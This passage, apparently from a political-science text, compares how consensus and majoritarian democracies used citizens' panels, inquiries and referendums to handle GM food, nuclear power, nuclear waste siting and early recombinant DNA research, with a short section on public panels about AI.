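The third meeting is the conference itself, which the press and public can attend. The experts answer the panel's questions and then face cross-examination. The panel then withdraws to write its report, often working into the early hours. Its members try to reach agreement by discussion, and the board's guidelines allow minority opinions only when members disagree very widely. The experts may correct technical errors in the draft but may not comment on the recommendations. The panel presents its report at a press conference,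 and the board delivers it to parliament.

Parliament has no legal duty to reply, but *Deliberative Impacts* (Goodin and Dryzek, 2006) describes an expectation in Denmark that parliament and the parties will. The board also takes the subject to a wider public. After the 1987 conference on gene technology in industry and agriculture, the board helped support more than 500 local meetings in three years (Levidow, 2007, *Contesting Lay/Expert Boundaries*).

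Some of the advice became policy. Parliament accepted the first panel's recommendation to exclude animals from a national research programme on gene technology. After conferences on these subjects, it also restricted food irradiation and, in 1992, stopped employers requiring blood tests from job applicants. Goodin and Dryzek concede that it might have done these things anyway. Danish legislators were sceptical. Heierbacher, in *The Danish Board of Technology*, cites a survey in which 75 percent of them knew about the conferences, but only 13 percent of that group, or about one in ten of all those surveyed, thought the conferences sometimes led to debates or initiatives in parliament.

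### How a citizens' assembly differs

People who answer a newspaper advertisement with a letter are unlikely to be typical of the public, so the organisers of a citizens' assembly send invitations to a large random sample and draw members by lot from those who accept. They usually balance the membership by age, sex, region and education. Most people still decline, so some self-selection remains. Assemblies also tend to have more members, more time and a more clearly defined role in the decision than consensus conferences.

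| Body | Members | Duration | What happens to its advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish consensus conference | 12–16 | Three weekends | Goes to parliament, with no duty to reply |
| British Columbia assembly, 2004 | 160 | About a year | Automatic referendum on any new voting system |
| Irish assembly, 2016–18 | 99 and a chair | 18 months, five subjects | Parliament considers it; constitutional changes need a referendum |
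| French climate convention, 2019–20 | 150 | Seven sessions in nine months | President promised to pass it on "without filter" |
| German-speaking Belgium, since 2019 | Council of 24; assemblies of 25–50 | Permanent council, temporary assemblies | Parliament and government must respond |

British Columbia, a Canadian province with plurality elections and one-party cabinets, gave its assembly the strongest mandate of the five. The legislature set it up unanimously and promised to put any proposal to the voters. Members studied electoral systems, held 50 public hearings and then deliberated for six weekends before recommending a form of proportional representation. Nearly 58 percent of voters supported it in May 2005, short of the 60 percent threshold the government had set.

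### One procedure in three political systems

In *Deliberative innovation to different effect*, Dryzek and Tucker (2008) compared consensus conferences on genetically modified (GM) food in Denmark, France and the United States. They asked who set up each panel, how legitimate people thought it was, and how it affected policy and public debate. They found that Denmark used such panels to integrate citizens into policymaking, France used them to manage a problem, and Americans used them to advocate a cause.

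They explain this by how each state treats people outside government. Denmark is "actively inclusive", meaning the state helps people take part and often pays for it. In the "passively inclusive" United States, groups that organise themselves can get a hearing, but the state does little to help them form. In "exclusive" France, few outsiders have regular access to decisions. These categories differ from Lijphart's, though active inclusion has much in common with corporatism and passive inclusion with pluralism.

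Denmark held a conference on GM food in March 1999. The panel called for strict risk assessment and effective controls, but not a complete ban. Levidow adds that it also wanted measures to stop a few companies from controlling the products. The state had by then subsidised debate on gene technology for more than a decade, including by giving money to environmental groups and trade unions. A parliamentary committee also used questions from campaigners to examine the regulators' decisions, so legislators were used to hearing from outsiders before the panel reported.

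The French conference of 1998 began as an attempt to resolve a crisis. Marris and Joly (1999) explain in *Between Consensus and Citizens* that France had sponsored a GM maize for EU-wide approval and then, in February 1997, refused to let its own farmers grow it. A new left-green government reversed the refusal that November and announced a public debate in the same press release. Environmental groups complained that the government was consulting people about a decision it had already made.

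The government left the organisation to OPECST, parliament's technology assessment committee, which followed the Danish procedure with a few exceptions. It kept interest groups off the steering committee and held no hearing for them. It also hired a marketing agency to recruit the panel, because it feared that pressure groups would plant members if it recruited through newspaper advertisements. Several environmental organisations distrusted the process so much that they refused to take part.

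In June the panel questioned 27 experts and spent 20 hours drafting its report. It accepted GM crops on conditions, including reliable labelling, new liability laws, more public research and a role for ordinary citizens in the regulatory system. Some members wanted a moratorium until the government met the conditions. About a week later Jean-Yves Le Déaut, the member of parliament in charge, submitted his own report. He agreed with most of the panel's points but wanted to keep citizens out of the expert committee that assessed GM crops. The panel had also asked for an end to the use of antibiotic-resistance genes in these crops, but he supported only a partial ban.

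In July the government approved two more kinds of GM maize and placed a two-year moratorium on crops, such as oilseed rape, that might cross with other species. It decided to judge antibiotic-resistance genes case by case. Ministers never replied to the panel directly, and their policy was essentially the one they had announced before it met. Marris and Joly still think the conference mattered, because it strengthened those in government who favoured caution and because the months of waiting gave new campaign groups time to organise.

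When nobody in power has asked for a citizen panel's advice, its report is useful mainly to campaigners who can quote it. In the United States, the University of New Hampshire convened the Just Food Citizen Panel (2002) with a grant from a private foundation. Its volunteers studied GM food for five months, heard seven experts and made 11 recommendations, including compulsory labelling and a new review of crops already on the market. Most of these needed action by Congress or federal agencies, which had not commissioned the panel and had no reason to respond to it.

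The panels' advice varied much less than its reception. In *Promethean Elites Encounter Precautionary Publics*, Dryzek, Goodin and colleagues (2009) found that citizens' panels on GM food were almost always more cautious than governing elites, whatever the circumstances. The political system therefore matters more after a panel reports than while it deliberates.

But three cases about one technology cannot prove this explanation. Timing may account for part of the difference. Denmark began its public discussion of gene technology in the 1980s, when there were few products to sell, whereas French ministers faced pending approvals, pressure from the European Commission and a possible trade dispute with the United States. A Danish government in that position might also have wanted a panel mainly to delay a decision.

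The results also do not show that consensus democracies are generally more open to public deliberation. Geissel and Michels (2018), in *Participatory developments in majoritarian and consensus democracies*, found no link between OECD countries' positions on the executives-parties dimension and their scores for public deliberation. Denmark scored 2.96 and the United States 2.70, while the consensual Netherlands scored 1.31, below Britain's 2.31. The scores are based on experts' judgements of how widely people discuss major policies, so they do not measure whether governments listen to citizens' panels, which is what Dryzek and Tucker wanted to know.

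### Two British experiments

Britain was not one of Dryzek and Tucker's cases, so it offers a rough test. Its first consensus conference, held in 1994, was on plant biotechnology. London's Science Museum proposed it and a public research council paid for it, partly in the hope of increasing support for the technology. The 16 panel members included a road sweeper, an airline pilot and a retired engineer, according to the Open University's *Consensus conferences*. Two members of the steering committee tried and failed to keep groups they considered extreme off the list of experts.

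The panel thought that British controls were among the strictest anywhere but could be improved. It also called for compulsory labelling and opposed any extension of patent rights. The organisers had insisted on a single report without minority views, and both sides of the debate then claimed that it supported them. The Science Museum described it as "qualified support" for plant biotechnology, while a campaign group published extracts under the title "Whose consensus?". Parliament had no pending decision on the subject. Levidow found that the report had one practical use, as environment officials welcomed it as a defence against pressure from industry and other ministries for looser regulation.

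By 2003 GM crops had become a national controversy, and the government sponsored a much larger public debate called GM Nation, alongside separate reviews of the science and of the costs and benefits. About 675 open meetings drew more than 20,000 people, all of whom had chosen to come. To check these volunteers' views against those of the wider public, the organisers recruited ten smaller groups that each met for two full days, a fortnight apart. They screened out politically active candidates, reasoning that people without strong opinions represented the public better.

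The official report found that people were uneasy about GM crops, saw little reason to grow them commercially soon, and became more hostile the more they engaged with the subject. A biotechnology industry group complained that activists had hijacked the open meetings. Ministers replied that existing regulation could deal with most of the concerns and that they would continue to judge each crop separately. They did promise steps on labelling and on keeping GM and conventional crops apart. Goodin and Dryzek count this as a modest success for the public, because the government had hoped to move policy in favour of GM crops and failed.

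The 1994 conference resembled the American pattern, since it had no connection to a decision and gave both sides something to quote. GM Nation was closer to the French pattern, because a government in difficulty designed it, decided whose views counted as public opinion and kept control of the outcome. Britain's political system had changed little between the two, so how a country uses a panel also depends on who pays for it and how urgently ministers need an answer.

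### Ireland, France and German-speaking Belgium

Later assemblies had closer links to government. Ireland's series began with a Constitutional Convention in 2012, in which 66 citizens sat with 33 politicians and a chair. It recommended same-sex marriage, and 62 percent of voters approved the change in 2015. The next assembly had no politicians among its 99 members. It spent five weekends on abortion, and 64 percent of members voted to allow it for any reason. A parliamentary committee examined the recommendations before the government called a referendum in 2018, which passed with 66 percent.

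The same assembly made 13 recommendations on climate change, and 80 percent of its members said they would pay higher taxes on carbon-intensive activities. Parliament later legislated for a carbon tax that would rise every year to €100 a tonne by 2030. The assembly may have made the tax easier to pass, but by then the Green Party had also joined the governing coalition.

Irish politicians have good reasons to use assemblies for constitutional questions. These questions require a referendum anyway, and an assembly gives an early sign of what voters might accept. That sign is unreliable, especially if politicians alter the proposal. In 2024 voters heavily rejected two amendments on family and care that followed from another assembly's work. The government had chosen weaker wording on care than that assembly wanted.

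Emmanuel Macron made a bolder promise to the 150 members of France's climate convention, which he convened after the "yellow vest" protests against a fuel tax. He said their proposals would go unfiltered to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulations. The members produced 149 proposals. Macron immediately rejected three, including a tax on dividends and a lower motorway speed limit, and ministers weakened many others before a climate law passed in 2021. The environmental news site Reporterre estimated that the government had adopted about 10 percent of the proposals unchanged. Ministers gave a far higher figure by counting measures they had adopted in part. The members met again to judge the government's response and gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

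No institution could make Macron keep his promise. A president with a parliamentary majority could set up the convention and drop its proposals without bargaining with anyone. One proposal, to write a duty to protect the environment into the constitution, did meet a veto player. The Senate and the National Assembly could not agree on the text, so the referendum on it never took place.

Belgium's German-speaking community, which has about 80,000 inhabitants, tried to solve this problem by law. In 2019 its parliament voted unanimously to create a permanent council of 24 citizens, who serve for 18 months. The council chooses subjects and calls separate assemblies of 25 to 50 people to study them. Legislators and ministers must discuss the recommendations with the assembly in public, say how they will carry them out, and give reasons for any they reject. The council then monitors what they do.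 Early subjects included nursing care, inclusive schooling and housing. The regional parliament can act on most of these subjects, but it has no authority over nuclear reactors or the safety of AI models.

### Objections and replies

Whoever sets the question can exclude the most important answers, even under a coalition government. In the early 1990s the German research ministry paid for an assessment of herbicide-resistant GM crops. About 50 people took part, including supporters, opponents and regulators, but there was no lay panel. Environmental groups wanted to compare the crops with other ways of controlling weeds, but the organisers refused. The groups withdrew before the end, also complaining about the volume of expert papers they had to read.

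Lay panels have shown some independence from their organisers. Members of the French panel interrupted their lecturers and brought experts back to points the experts had avoided, which surprised observers on all sides. But a panel can question only the witnesses who appear before it. The Danish steering committee, which includes all sides, and the Belgian council, which sets the agenda without ministers, therefore protect a panel's independence better than its members' persistence does.

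The technical difficulty of the subject is another problem for lay panels. The encyclopedia entry on consensus conferences lists some common errors, such as worrying most about whichever risk has been in the news, and argues that skilled facilitators can correct the worst of them. To support its doubts about the science, the New Hampshire panel directed readers to "Unraveling the DNA Myth", a magazine essay by Barry Commoner, one of its own seven witnesses. With so few experts, one unorthodox scientist can have a lot of influence. Yet the panel's main argument did not depend on him. Every expert had said that nobody could quantify the potential harm, so the members concluded that the rapid spread of GM crops was premature. Citizens can judge how much uncertainty to accept without being able to check the biology.

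Governments can also take the advice they like and ignore the rest. In New South Wales, the state premier reportedly promised drinks companies that he would not legislate for deposits on containers, whatever a citizens' jury recommended. Goodin and Dryzek point out that ignoring a panel can backfire, because if its advice supports a government's opponents and ministers do nothing, those opponents may reasonably decide that stronger protest is justified. The threat of protest is a weaker protection than a legal duty to respond, and it requires organised opponents who care about the subject.

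Voters do not elect a panel's members and cannot remove them for bad advice. OPECST stressed this in 1998, insisting that the opinion of 15 citizens could not replace public debate and that politicians would still decide. The objection is weak when a panel only advises, and British Columbia answered it by letting voters make the final decision. The objection becomes serious when ministers use a panel's approval to dismiss critics.

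Levidow suspects that this is often the purpose. He argues that state-sponsored panels turn arguments about who directs a technology, and whether society needs it, into narrower arguments about how to regulate its risks. His cases support this, since the panels repeatedly raised concerns about corporate control but recommended labels, monitoring and better safety rules. Better safety rules would be a good result for someone worried mainly about catastrophe. But a panel that can discuss only the conditions for building a technology can't recommend against building it, even when that is the safest course.

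### Panels on AI

Public panels on AI have so far had weak mandates. Connected by Data, a campaign group, organised the People's Panel on AI, which met in November 2023 at the time of the British government's AI Safety Summit. No minister had undertaken to reply to the panel. Its eleven members, selected from the public to be diverse, attended public events about AI held alongside the summit and then made seven recommendations. These included a global body to govern AI, a British system with citizens at its centre, a continuing national conversation, and training for people whose work would change. The summit concentrated on the dangers of the most capable models, but the panel had a much broader subject and proposed no specific precautions against a catastrophe.

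Belgium's government convened a panel of 60 residents, selected by lot, while the country held the presidency of the Council of the European Union in 2024. The panel met over three weekends between February and April and drew up nine messages about how the EU should handle AI. The organisers asked about AI in general rather than catastrophic risk in particular. The panel also came too late to influence the most important decision, the text of the EU's AI Act, which negotiators had agreed on in December 2023.

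Companies have also commissioned public deliberation. In 2023 Meta worked with Stanford University on an online forum about how AI chatbots should behave, with more than 1,500 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Meta chose the subject and could decide what to do with the answers, so the forum had even less connection to lawmaking than the New Hampshire panel.

A panel on catastrophic AI risk could say what evidence of safety developers should have to produce before releasing a model, or how much delay would be acceptable, though it could not settle how likely a disaster is. It would have to hear from the developers, who know most about their own systems, and its members would need to know who was speaking. GM Nation's organisers gave the smaller groups a workbook of conflicting claims about GM crops but made the mistake of removing the names of the people and organisations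 behind them, so participants could not tell which claims came from the industry.

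## Nuclear power and the burial of its waste

Nuclear power provides the longest record of how consensus and majoritarian democracies handle dangerous technology. Governments began building commercial reactors in the 1950s, and mass protests followed in the 1970s. Spent fuel stays hazardous for more than 100,000 years. There is now half a century of evidence on how democracies argued about the risk and whether their decisions lasted.

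### Kitschelt's four countries

In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared anti-nuclear movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. The movements had similar aims but behaved very differently, and he traced the differences to two features of the state, access to policy and the capacity to carry it out. Access is open when a country has many parties, a legislature that can act independently of the cabinet, and regular contact between ministries and a wide range of groups. Capacity is strong when the central government controls lower levels of government, has a firm hold over industry and rarely loses in court.

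| Country | Access | Capacity | Protest | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Open | Strong | Mostly through official channels | Substantial change |
| United States | Open | Weak | Mostly through official channels | New procedures, then near-deadlock |
| France | Closed | Strong | Mostly confrontation | Limited reform on the government's terms |
| West Germany | Closed | Weak | Both confrontation and official channels | Deadlock and very little new policy |

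Opponents' access to nuclear policymaking varied among both consensus and majoritarian democracies. Policymaking was open to them in consensual Sweden and the moderately majoritarian United States, but closed in majoritarian France and in West Germany, which had coalition governments. A coalition gives its member parties a say, but in the mid-1970s every party in the Bundestag supported nuclear power. Opponents therefore occupied building sites and went to court. Proportional elections helped them later, when the new Green Party won seats in 1983.

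France's government had little need to compromise. Kitschelt notes that the Socialists allowed local referendums on nuclear projects in the early 1980s, but regional bodies could overrule the results. He also considers a rival explanation, that governments protect nuclear power most in countries without strong oil companies. This would fit France and the United States, but West Germany and Sweden, like France, had weak energy industries, yet they retreated from nuclear power.

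Courts mattered less than many campaigners hoped. When Kitschelt wrote, no appeals court in the United States or West Germany had permanently revoked a reactor's licence. In 1988, however, a West German federal court annulled the licence of the Mülheim-Kärlich reactor, which had been running for about a year. Lawsuits could also cause expensive delays. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* describes how German ecologists used the courts, the federal system and waste-disposal laws to hold up new plants. But the number of lawsuits is a poor guide to their effect. Boyle's *Political Frames and Legal Activity* found considerable anti-nuclear litigation in France too, where the building programme went ahead almost as planned.

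### A wider test

Four countries are too few to rule out other explanations, and Dieter Rucht judged the theory too simple even for three of them in *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles* (1990). Kolb therefore examined eighteen rich democracies up to the Chernobyl accident in 1986 in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*. For each country, he estimated the share of intended reactors that the government or industry cancelled or closed early. He rejected nuclear power's share of electricity as a measure because it doesn't show how many reactors a country had planned. Switzerland got 37 percent of its electricity from reactors and Canada 12 percent, yet the Swiss anti-nuclear movement had stopped far more of its country's programme. This may help explain why the cross-national data on energy shares, mentioned earlier, showed no effect of institutions on nuclear power.

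Kolb found that movements achieved most where the political parties disagreed with one another, or among themselves, about nuclear power, and that the strength of the protests made no significant difference. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy* similarly argues that neither hostile public opinion nor large protests are enough to change policy.

Across all eighteen countries, open institutions made no significant difference either. The difference became significant when Kolb excluded Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, which had planned reactors but never introduced nuclear power. He argues that a government that has spent little on a technology can easily give it up under any constitution. Once it has spent heavily, opponents can usually only obstruct the programme, and for that they need courts, referendums or a second chamber. The reasoning is plausible, but fourteen countries make a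 small sample, and the Netherlands and Spain do not fit the pattern.

Kolb and Kitschelt also disagree about which countries are open. Kolb's index rates West Germany among the most open and Sweden as relatively closed, the reverse of Kitschelt's view. Three of Kolb's six indicators (federalism, a second chamber and judicial review) belong to Lijphart's federal-unitary dimension, while Kitschelt gave more weight to whether parties and ministries took up outsiders' demands. In 1977, a West German opponent of nuclear power could get a hearing from a judge but not from any party in parliament, whereas a Swede could vote for the Centre Party, which wanted to close the reactors and whose leader was prime minister.

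### The German commission and its four energy paths

The Bundestag voted unanimously for an Enquete commission on nuclear policy on 29 March 1979, the day after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began. *Bericht der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergie-Politik“* (1980) describes how the commission's seven legislators and eight experts worked. The experts included a reactor safety specialist, a trade union official, someone from an electricity company and a member of an ecological institute.

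The chairman, the Social Democrat Reinhard Ueberhorst, asked supporters of nuclear power to help design an energy supply without it, and opponents to define technical conditions under which they would accept it. The commission also hired a critic of the government's waste plans to write a study of disposal. It met mostly in private so that members could change their positions more easily.

Members could not agree on a forecast, so they described four possible energy systems up to 2030 and tested each on a computer model.

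| Path | Economic growth to 2000 | Energy saving | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 percent a year | Existing trend | Large expansion, with breeder reactors after 2000 |
| 2 | 2.0 percent a year | Strong | Smaller expansion |
| 3 | 2.0 percent a year | Very strong | None after 2000 |
| 4 | 2.0 percent a year | Extreme | None |

The whole commission accepted this description and agreed to judge energy systems by their cost and their effects on the environment, society and other countries. It also agreed on many of the assumptions behind the figures. The remaining disagreement was about how much energy people could save and what kind of economy they wanted, which legislators were competent to argue about. For the 1980s, the commission looked for measures that both sides could support without first settling the long-term goal. Those recommendations won broad majorities but not unanimity.

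Two of the experts, Helmut Schaefer and Adolf Birkhofer, complained that the fifty-year paths had left no room for serious study of the next fifteen years. They recalled a German engineer who in 1929 had predicted two million vehicles by 1980, when West Germany alone had over 26 million. Their objection applies to any deliberation about a distant danger, although the paths were meant to clarify choices rather than predict the future.

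The agreement weakened soon after the report appeared. The three Christian Democratic legislators opposed continuing the commission because they expected it to learn little more and wanted faster decisions. But in September 1980 they joined Lenzer, Pfeifer and colleagues (1980) in complaining, in *Stellungnahme der Bundesregierung zum Bericht der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergiepolitik“*, that the government had still taken no position on the report. According to a later Bundestag report, the next parliament set up a second commission in May 1981 by majority vote, on a motion from the governing parties alone.

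The most contested project was a breeder reactor at Kalkar, designed to produce plutonium as well as electricity. The Bundestag had reserved the right to decide whether the reactor should start. It gave approval after a change of government in 1982, but the state of North Rhine-Westphalia withheld the operating licence and the project ended in 1991. The state's legal veto therefore had more effect on the reactor than two years of careful discussion. Researchers continued to use the four paths. For *Sozialverträglichkeit unterschiedlicher Energiesysteme*, Renn, Albrecht-Lohmar and colleagues asked interest groups what mattered in an energy system, then had experts and randomly selected people judge the paths by those standards.

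### Sweden's referendum and Britain's inquiries

Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power. In 1976 the Centre Party's opposition to nuclear power had helped end four decades of Social Democratic rule, but the Centre Party's coalition partners supported the reactors. They compromised on a 1977 law that let owners fuel a new reactor only if they could show how to dispose of its waste safely. The coalition broke up over nuclear power the following year. After the Three Mile Island accident, the Social Democrats accepted a referendum, partly to keep the subject out of the 1979 election.

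Voters had three options in March 1980, and all of them ended in a phase-out.

| Option | Main supporters | Proposal | Vote, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | Moderates | Use up to twelve reactors, then phase them out | 18.9 |
| Line 2 | Social Democrats, Liberals | The same, with more public ownership and energy saving | 39.1 |
| Line 3 | Centre Party, Communists | Build no more and close the existing six within ten years | 38.7 |

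The Swedish referendum offered no option to keep nuclear power permanently, though many supporters of Line 1 wanted that. The parties had designed the options around their own divisions, and the result allowed both sides to claim victory. Parliament decided to finish the twelve reactors and close them by 2010. The ballot gave voters a closing date to debate but little information about what would replace the electricity, whereas the German commission had worked out what each choice would require.

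Britain used public inquiries, in which an inspector hears evidence on a planning application and advises the minister. In 1977 Sir Roger Parker, a High Court judge, led a 100-day inquiry into a proposed plant at Windscale (now Sellafield) that would recover uranium and plutonium from spent fuel. Objectors could cross-examine the company's witnesses, a right that the Danish lay panels also had but most German campaigners did not. Parker recommended approval, and the House of Commons agreed by a large majority in May 1978. The sociologist Brian Wynne later argued that Parker had treated a choice between possible futures as a question of fact that a judge could settle.

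The Sizewell B inquiry, under Sir Frank Layfield, sat for 340 days between 1983 and 1985. It examined the safety, cost and need for a pressurised-water reactor, a type new to Britain's power stations. The electricity board had to defend its figures in public, but the objectors had far fewer resources because the government refused to pay their costs. Layfield recommended approval, and the reactor opened in 1995.

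Ministers had hoped Sizewell B would be the first of a series of reactors. The privatisation of the electricity industry in 1989 stopped the others, because potential investors examined the costs and refused to take them on. Opponents at the Sizewell inquiry had made similar economic arguments for years, but they had no control over the funding. Parliament has since narrowed the inquiries. Under the Planning Act 2008, ministers settle the national need for new reactors in a policy statement, and inspectors normally have six months to examine each project.

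### Whether agreement lasted

Germany's nuclear phase-out began in 2000, when the coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the electricity companies that each reactor would close after producing a fixed amount of power, equivalent to a life of about 32 years. A law followed in 2002. The Christian Democrats and Free Democrats had not joined the agreement and promised to undo it.

In 2010 the Christian Democrats and Free Democrats were governing Germany together and were able to extend its reactors' lives by an average of twelve years. They no longer had a majority in the upper house, so they argued that the law did not need that chamber's consent. A few months later the Fukushima accident and an approaching state election changed Angela Merkel's mind. In June 2011 the Bundestag voted by 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022.

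The second phase-out survived two changes of coalition and an energy crisis. After Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, the government kept the last three reactors open for an extra three and a half months, until 15 April 2023. The phase-out lasted partly because it had broader support than the 2002 law. Both the Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats had voted for closure, and at least one of them was in every later government. Companies had also stopped ordering fuel and training staff, and each dismantled reactor made a reversal more expensive. In 2021 the government agreed to pay the companies about €2.4 billion in compensation.

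Sweden's phase-out started with wider support than Germany's but did not last. The 2010 deadline was thirty years away when it was set, so the first governments did not have to close any reactors. Parliament had already dropped the deadline when the two reactors at Barsebäck closed, in 1999 and 2005. In 2009 the Centre Party accepted new reactors as part of an agreement with its centre-right allies. The next year parliament voted by 174 to 172 to allow replacement reactors, and there was no second chamber that could block the decision.

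Five parties tried again in 2016, agreeing to aim for fully renewable electricity by 2040 but setting no closing date for reactors. Two of them left the agreement in 2019. After the 2022 election, a new right-wing government replaced the renewable target with a "fossil-free" one, and in 2025 parliament approved state loans for building reactors.

Coalition government alone therefore did not make either policy durable. Parties likely to return to power had not agreed to the 2002 German law, and Swedish parties that had once agreed changed their minds. Sweden's distant deadline weakened its commitment further. Majoritarian Britain has supported new reactors under Labour, coalition and Conservative governments since 2008 because the two largest parties happen to agree.

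The longest-lasting refusals of nuclear power often came early. Denmark and Austria, two of the five countries in Kirchhof's *Pathways into and out of Nuclear Power in Western Europe*, never produced commercial nuclear electricity. Denmark's parliament removed reactors from its energy plans in 1985, before the country had built any. Austrian voters narrowly rejected a finished reactor in 1978, and it never started. Both countries are consensus democracies, but so are Finland and Switzerland, which built reactors and kept them.

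### Finding a place for the waste

A country that closes its reactors still has to deal with the spent fuel. Most governments plan to seal it in a repository several hundred metres underground. The repository's benefits will last far longer than any electoral system, while the disruption falls now on the one district that hosts it. The table compares six countries.

| Country | Who decides on a site | Local right to refuse | Main events | Position in 2026 |
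|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Government and parliament | Municipality has a full veto | Host agreed in 2000, parliament in 2001; construction licence in 2015 | Built; awaiting an operating licence at the start of the year |
| Sweden | Government, after regulatory and court review | Municipal veto with a narrow exception | Forsmark chosen in 2009; government approval in 2022 | Under construction since January 2025 |
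| Switzerland | Government and parliament, with a possible national referendum | None since 2005 | Site north of Zurich proposed in 2022; application in 2024 | Application under review |
| Germany | Bundestag, by law at each stage | None | Gorleben named in 1977 and excluded in 2020 | Still searching |
| Britain | Ministers, after a local test of support | Community can withdraw | Sellafield plan refused in 1997; new searches in 2008 and 2018 | No site chosen |
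| United States | President and Congress | State veto that Congress can override | Yucca Mountain chosen in 1987; funding ended around 2010 | No repository for commercial spent fuel under development |

Three of the four consensus democracies have got further than the two majoritarian ones. Their political systems may not be the reason, because other countries do not fit the pattern. Canada, a majoritarian democracy, invited communities to volunteer in 2010 and in November 2024 chose a site in Ontario with the agreement of the town of Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation. France, where local people have no veto, applied in 2023 for permission to build a repository at Bure. Germany has coalition governments and long experience of commissions, but it has no site.

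Germany and the United States made a similar mistake. In 1977 the premier of Lower Saxony chose the salt dome at Gorleben after a brief and largely secret selection, and local farmers blockaded the site for decades. A federal law of 2013 restarted the search across the whole country, and the geological agency excluded Gorleben in 2020. Citizens chosen by lot now sit on the body that oversees the search. The original target for a decision was 2031, but the agency has since said it could take until 2046 or later.

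In 1987 Congress narrowed the search for an American burial site to Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a state with few votes in Congress and no reactors. Nevada's governor vetoed the site in 2002, but both chambers overrode him. The state continued to oppose the site. Harry Reid, one of its senators, became majority leader in 2007 and helped cut off the project's funding, and the Obama administration tried to withdraw the licence application in 2010. The law naming Yucca Mountain is still in force but, like the act that created the Office of Technology Assessment, has no practical effect without funding. In January 2026 the Department of Energy invited states to volunteer to host new nuclear sites, possibly including waste disposal.

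### What consent explains, and what it does not

Swedish municipalities could refuse a nuclear waste repository before the industry had spent much money on them. Storuman did so by local referendum in 1995, and Malå in 1997. The waste company eventually studied Östhammar and Oskarshamn, which already had nuclear plants. The two municipalities agreed that whichever did not get the repository would receive three quarters of a development fund worth up to two billion kronor, so neither had to accept the waste to get the money. Östhammar's council gave its final consent in 2020. The local veto added a veto player, but it exposed opposition early, and the council's consent left one fewer opponent able to stop the project.

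Local consent is still not enough to secure a burial site, and the outcome may depend on who defines the "community" that must consent. Britain adopted a voluntary approach in 2008. In 2013 two Cumbrian districts wanted to continue, but the county council above them refused. Ministers then changed the rules so that a county could not block the process alone. Lincolnshire's council nevertheless withdrew from the new search in 2025, which left only two areas, both near Sellafield.

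A local veto is not always necessary either. Voters in the Swiss canton of Nidwalden twice rejected a repository for less radioactive waste, in 1995 and 2002. Parliament responded by abolishing the cantonal veto and giving voters the right to demand a national referendum instead. The authorities then spent fourteen years comparing regions, with local conferences at each stage, before the waste company proposed a site. This procedure has worked so far, but the national vote, if there is one, is several years away.

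A local veto is a greater obstacle where suitable rock is scarce. Old, hard bedrock lies under most of Finland and Sweden, so a company refused in one place can try another. Switzerland's most suitable clay lies in a small part of the north, where a few refusals could end the search. Geology cannot explain the German record, because the country has salt, clay and granite to choose from. Nor did it settle the argument in Sweden, where the environmental court advised the government in 2018 that the copper canisters might corrode too quickly. Ministers asked for more evidence before they approved the project.

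The effects of trust and familiarity are harder to separate from those of the procedure. Eurajoki in Finland and Östhammar in Sweden both had reactors, and many residents worked in them or knew people who did. *Energy Opinion Compared Across Time and Space* (Holmberg and Hedberg 2013) reports that Swedes who oppose nuclear power also tend to see the problems of its waste differently from those who support it. A community that already accepts a reactor is therefore more likely to believe the engineers about the repository. But familiarity alone did not produce a site at Sellafield, and Finns' and Swedes' high trust in public authorities may partly result from institutions that let them refuse.

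The clearest contribution of consensus politics came earlier, with Sweden's 1977 law, which forced the industry to develop a disposal method that Finland later adopted. An anti-nuclear party in the cabinet had obtained the law while reactor owners still needed the government's approval. Countries that licensed their reactors before looking for a burial site had much less leverage over the owners.

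## Genetic engineering and embryo research

Genetic engineering researchers warned about the risks of their own work before it had harmed anyone, whereas protests against nuclear power began when reactors were already running. No engineered organism has caused an epidemic since, so the record shows how governments respond to an early warning but not whose rules prevented the most harm.

### Asilomar and the bills that failed

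In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to combine bacterial genes with those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. The result would be recombinant DNA, or genetic material joined from different organisms. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop taught by the virologist Robert Pollack, who telephoned Berg to object. Huzair (2020) explains in *Risk and regulatory culture* that Pollack feared tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut.

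In 1974 Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to suspend the experiments that worried them most. About 150 molecular biologists met the following February at Asilomar, in California, to agree on how to resume. Sixteen reporters and a few lawyers attended, but nobody represented the wider public. The lawyers warned that federal agencies would step in if the scientists could not agree on rules of their own. On the last morning, the participants voted to restart most of the work with safeguards.

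The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines in 1976. These matched each experiment to one of four types of laboratory, from an ordinary bench to a sealed facility. For riskier work, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines prohibited a few experiments. But they were a condition of federal funding, so private companies could legally ignore them.

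In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Donald Fredrickson recalls years of angry argument after the conference, when he was director of the NIH. He thinks the scientists' voluntary restraint put their own freedom at risk. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the mayor tried to stop the research at Harvard. Time's *Doomsday* reports that the universities paused some experiments while eight residents studied the question for the city council. In February 1977 the council let the work resume under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. Unlike most later citizens' panels, this one advised a body that had to make a decision.

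Congress considered 16 bills in 1977 and passed none of them. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a federal commission like the one that regulated nuclear energy. According to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015), his bill failed in a House committee partly because two chairmen disliked each other. Scientists had also lobbied hard against legislation, and they could stop a bill in Congress by defeating it at any one stage.

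Officials began to relax the guidelines at the end of the decade. By then, many biologists believed experience had shown that the risks were small. The historian Susan Wright, on whose work Huzair draws, gives more weight to pressure from industry.

### Trade unionists on a British safety committee

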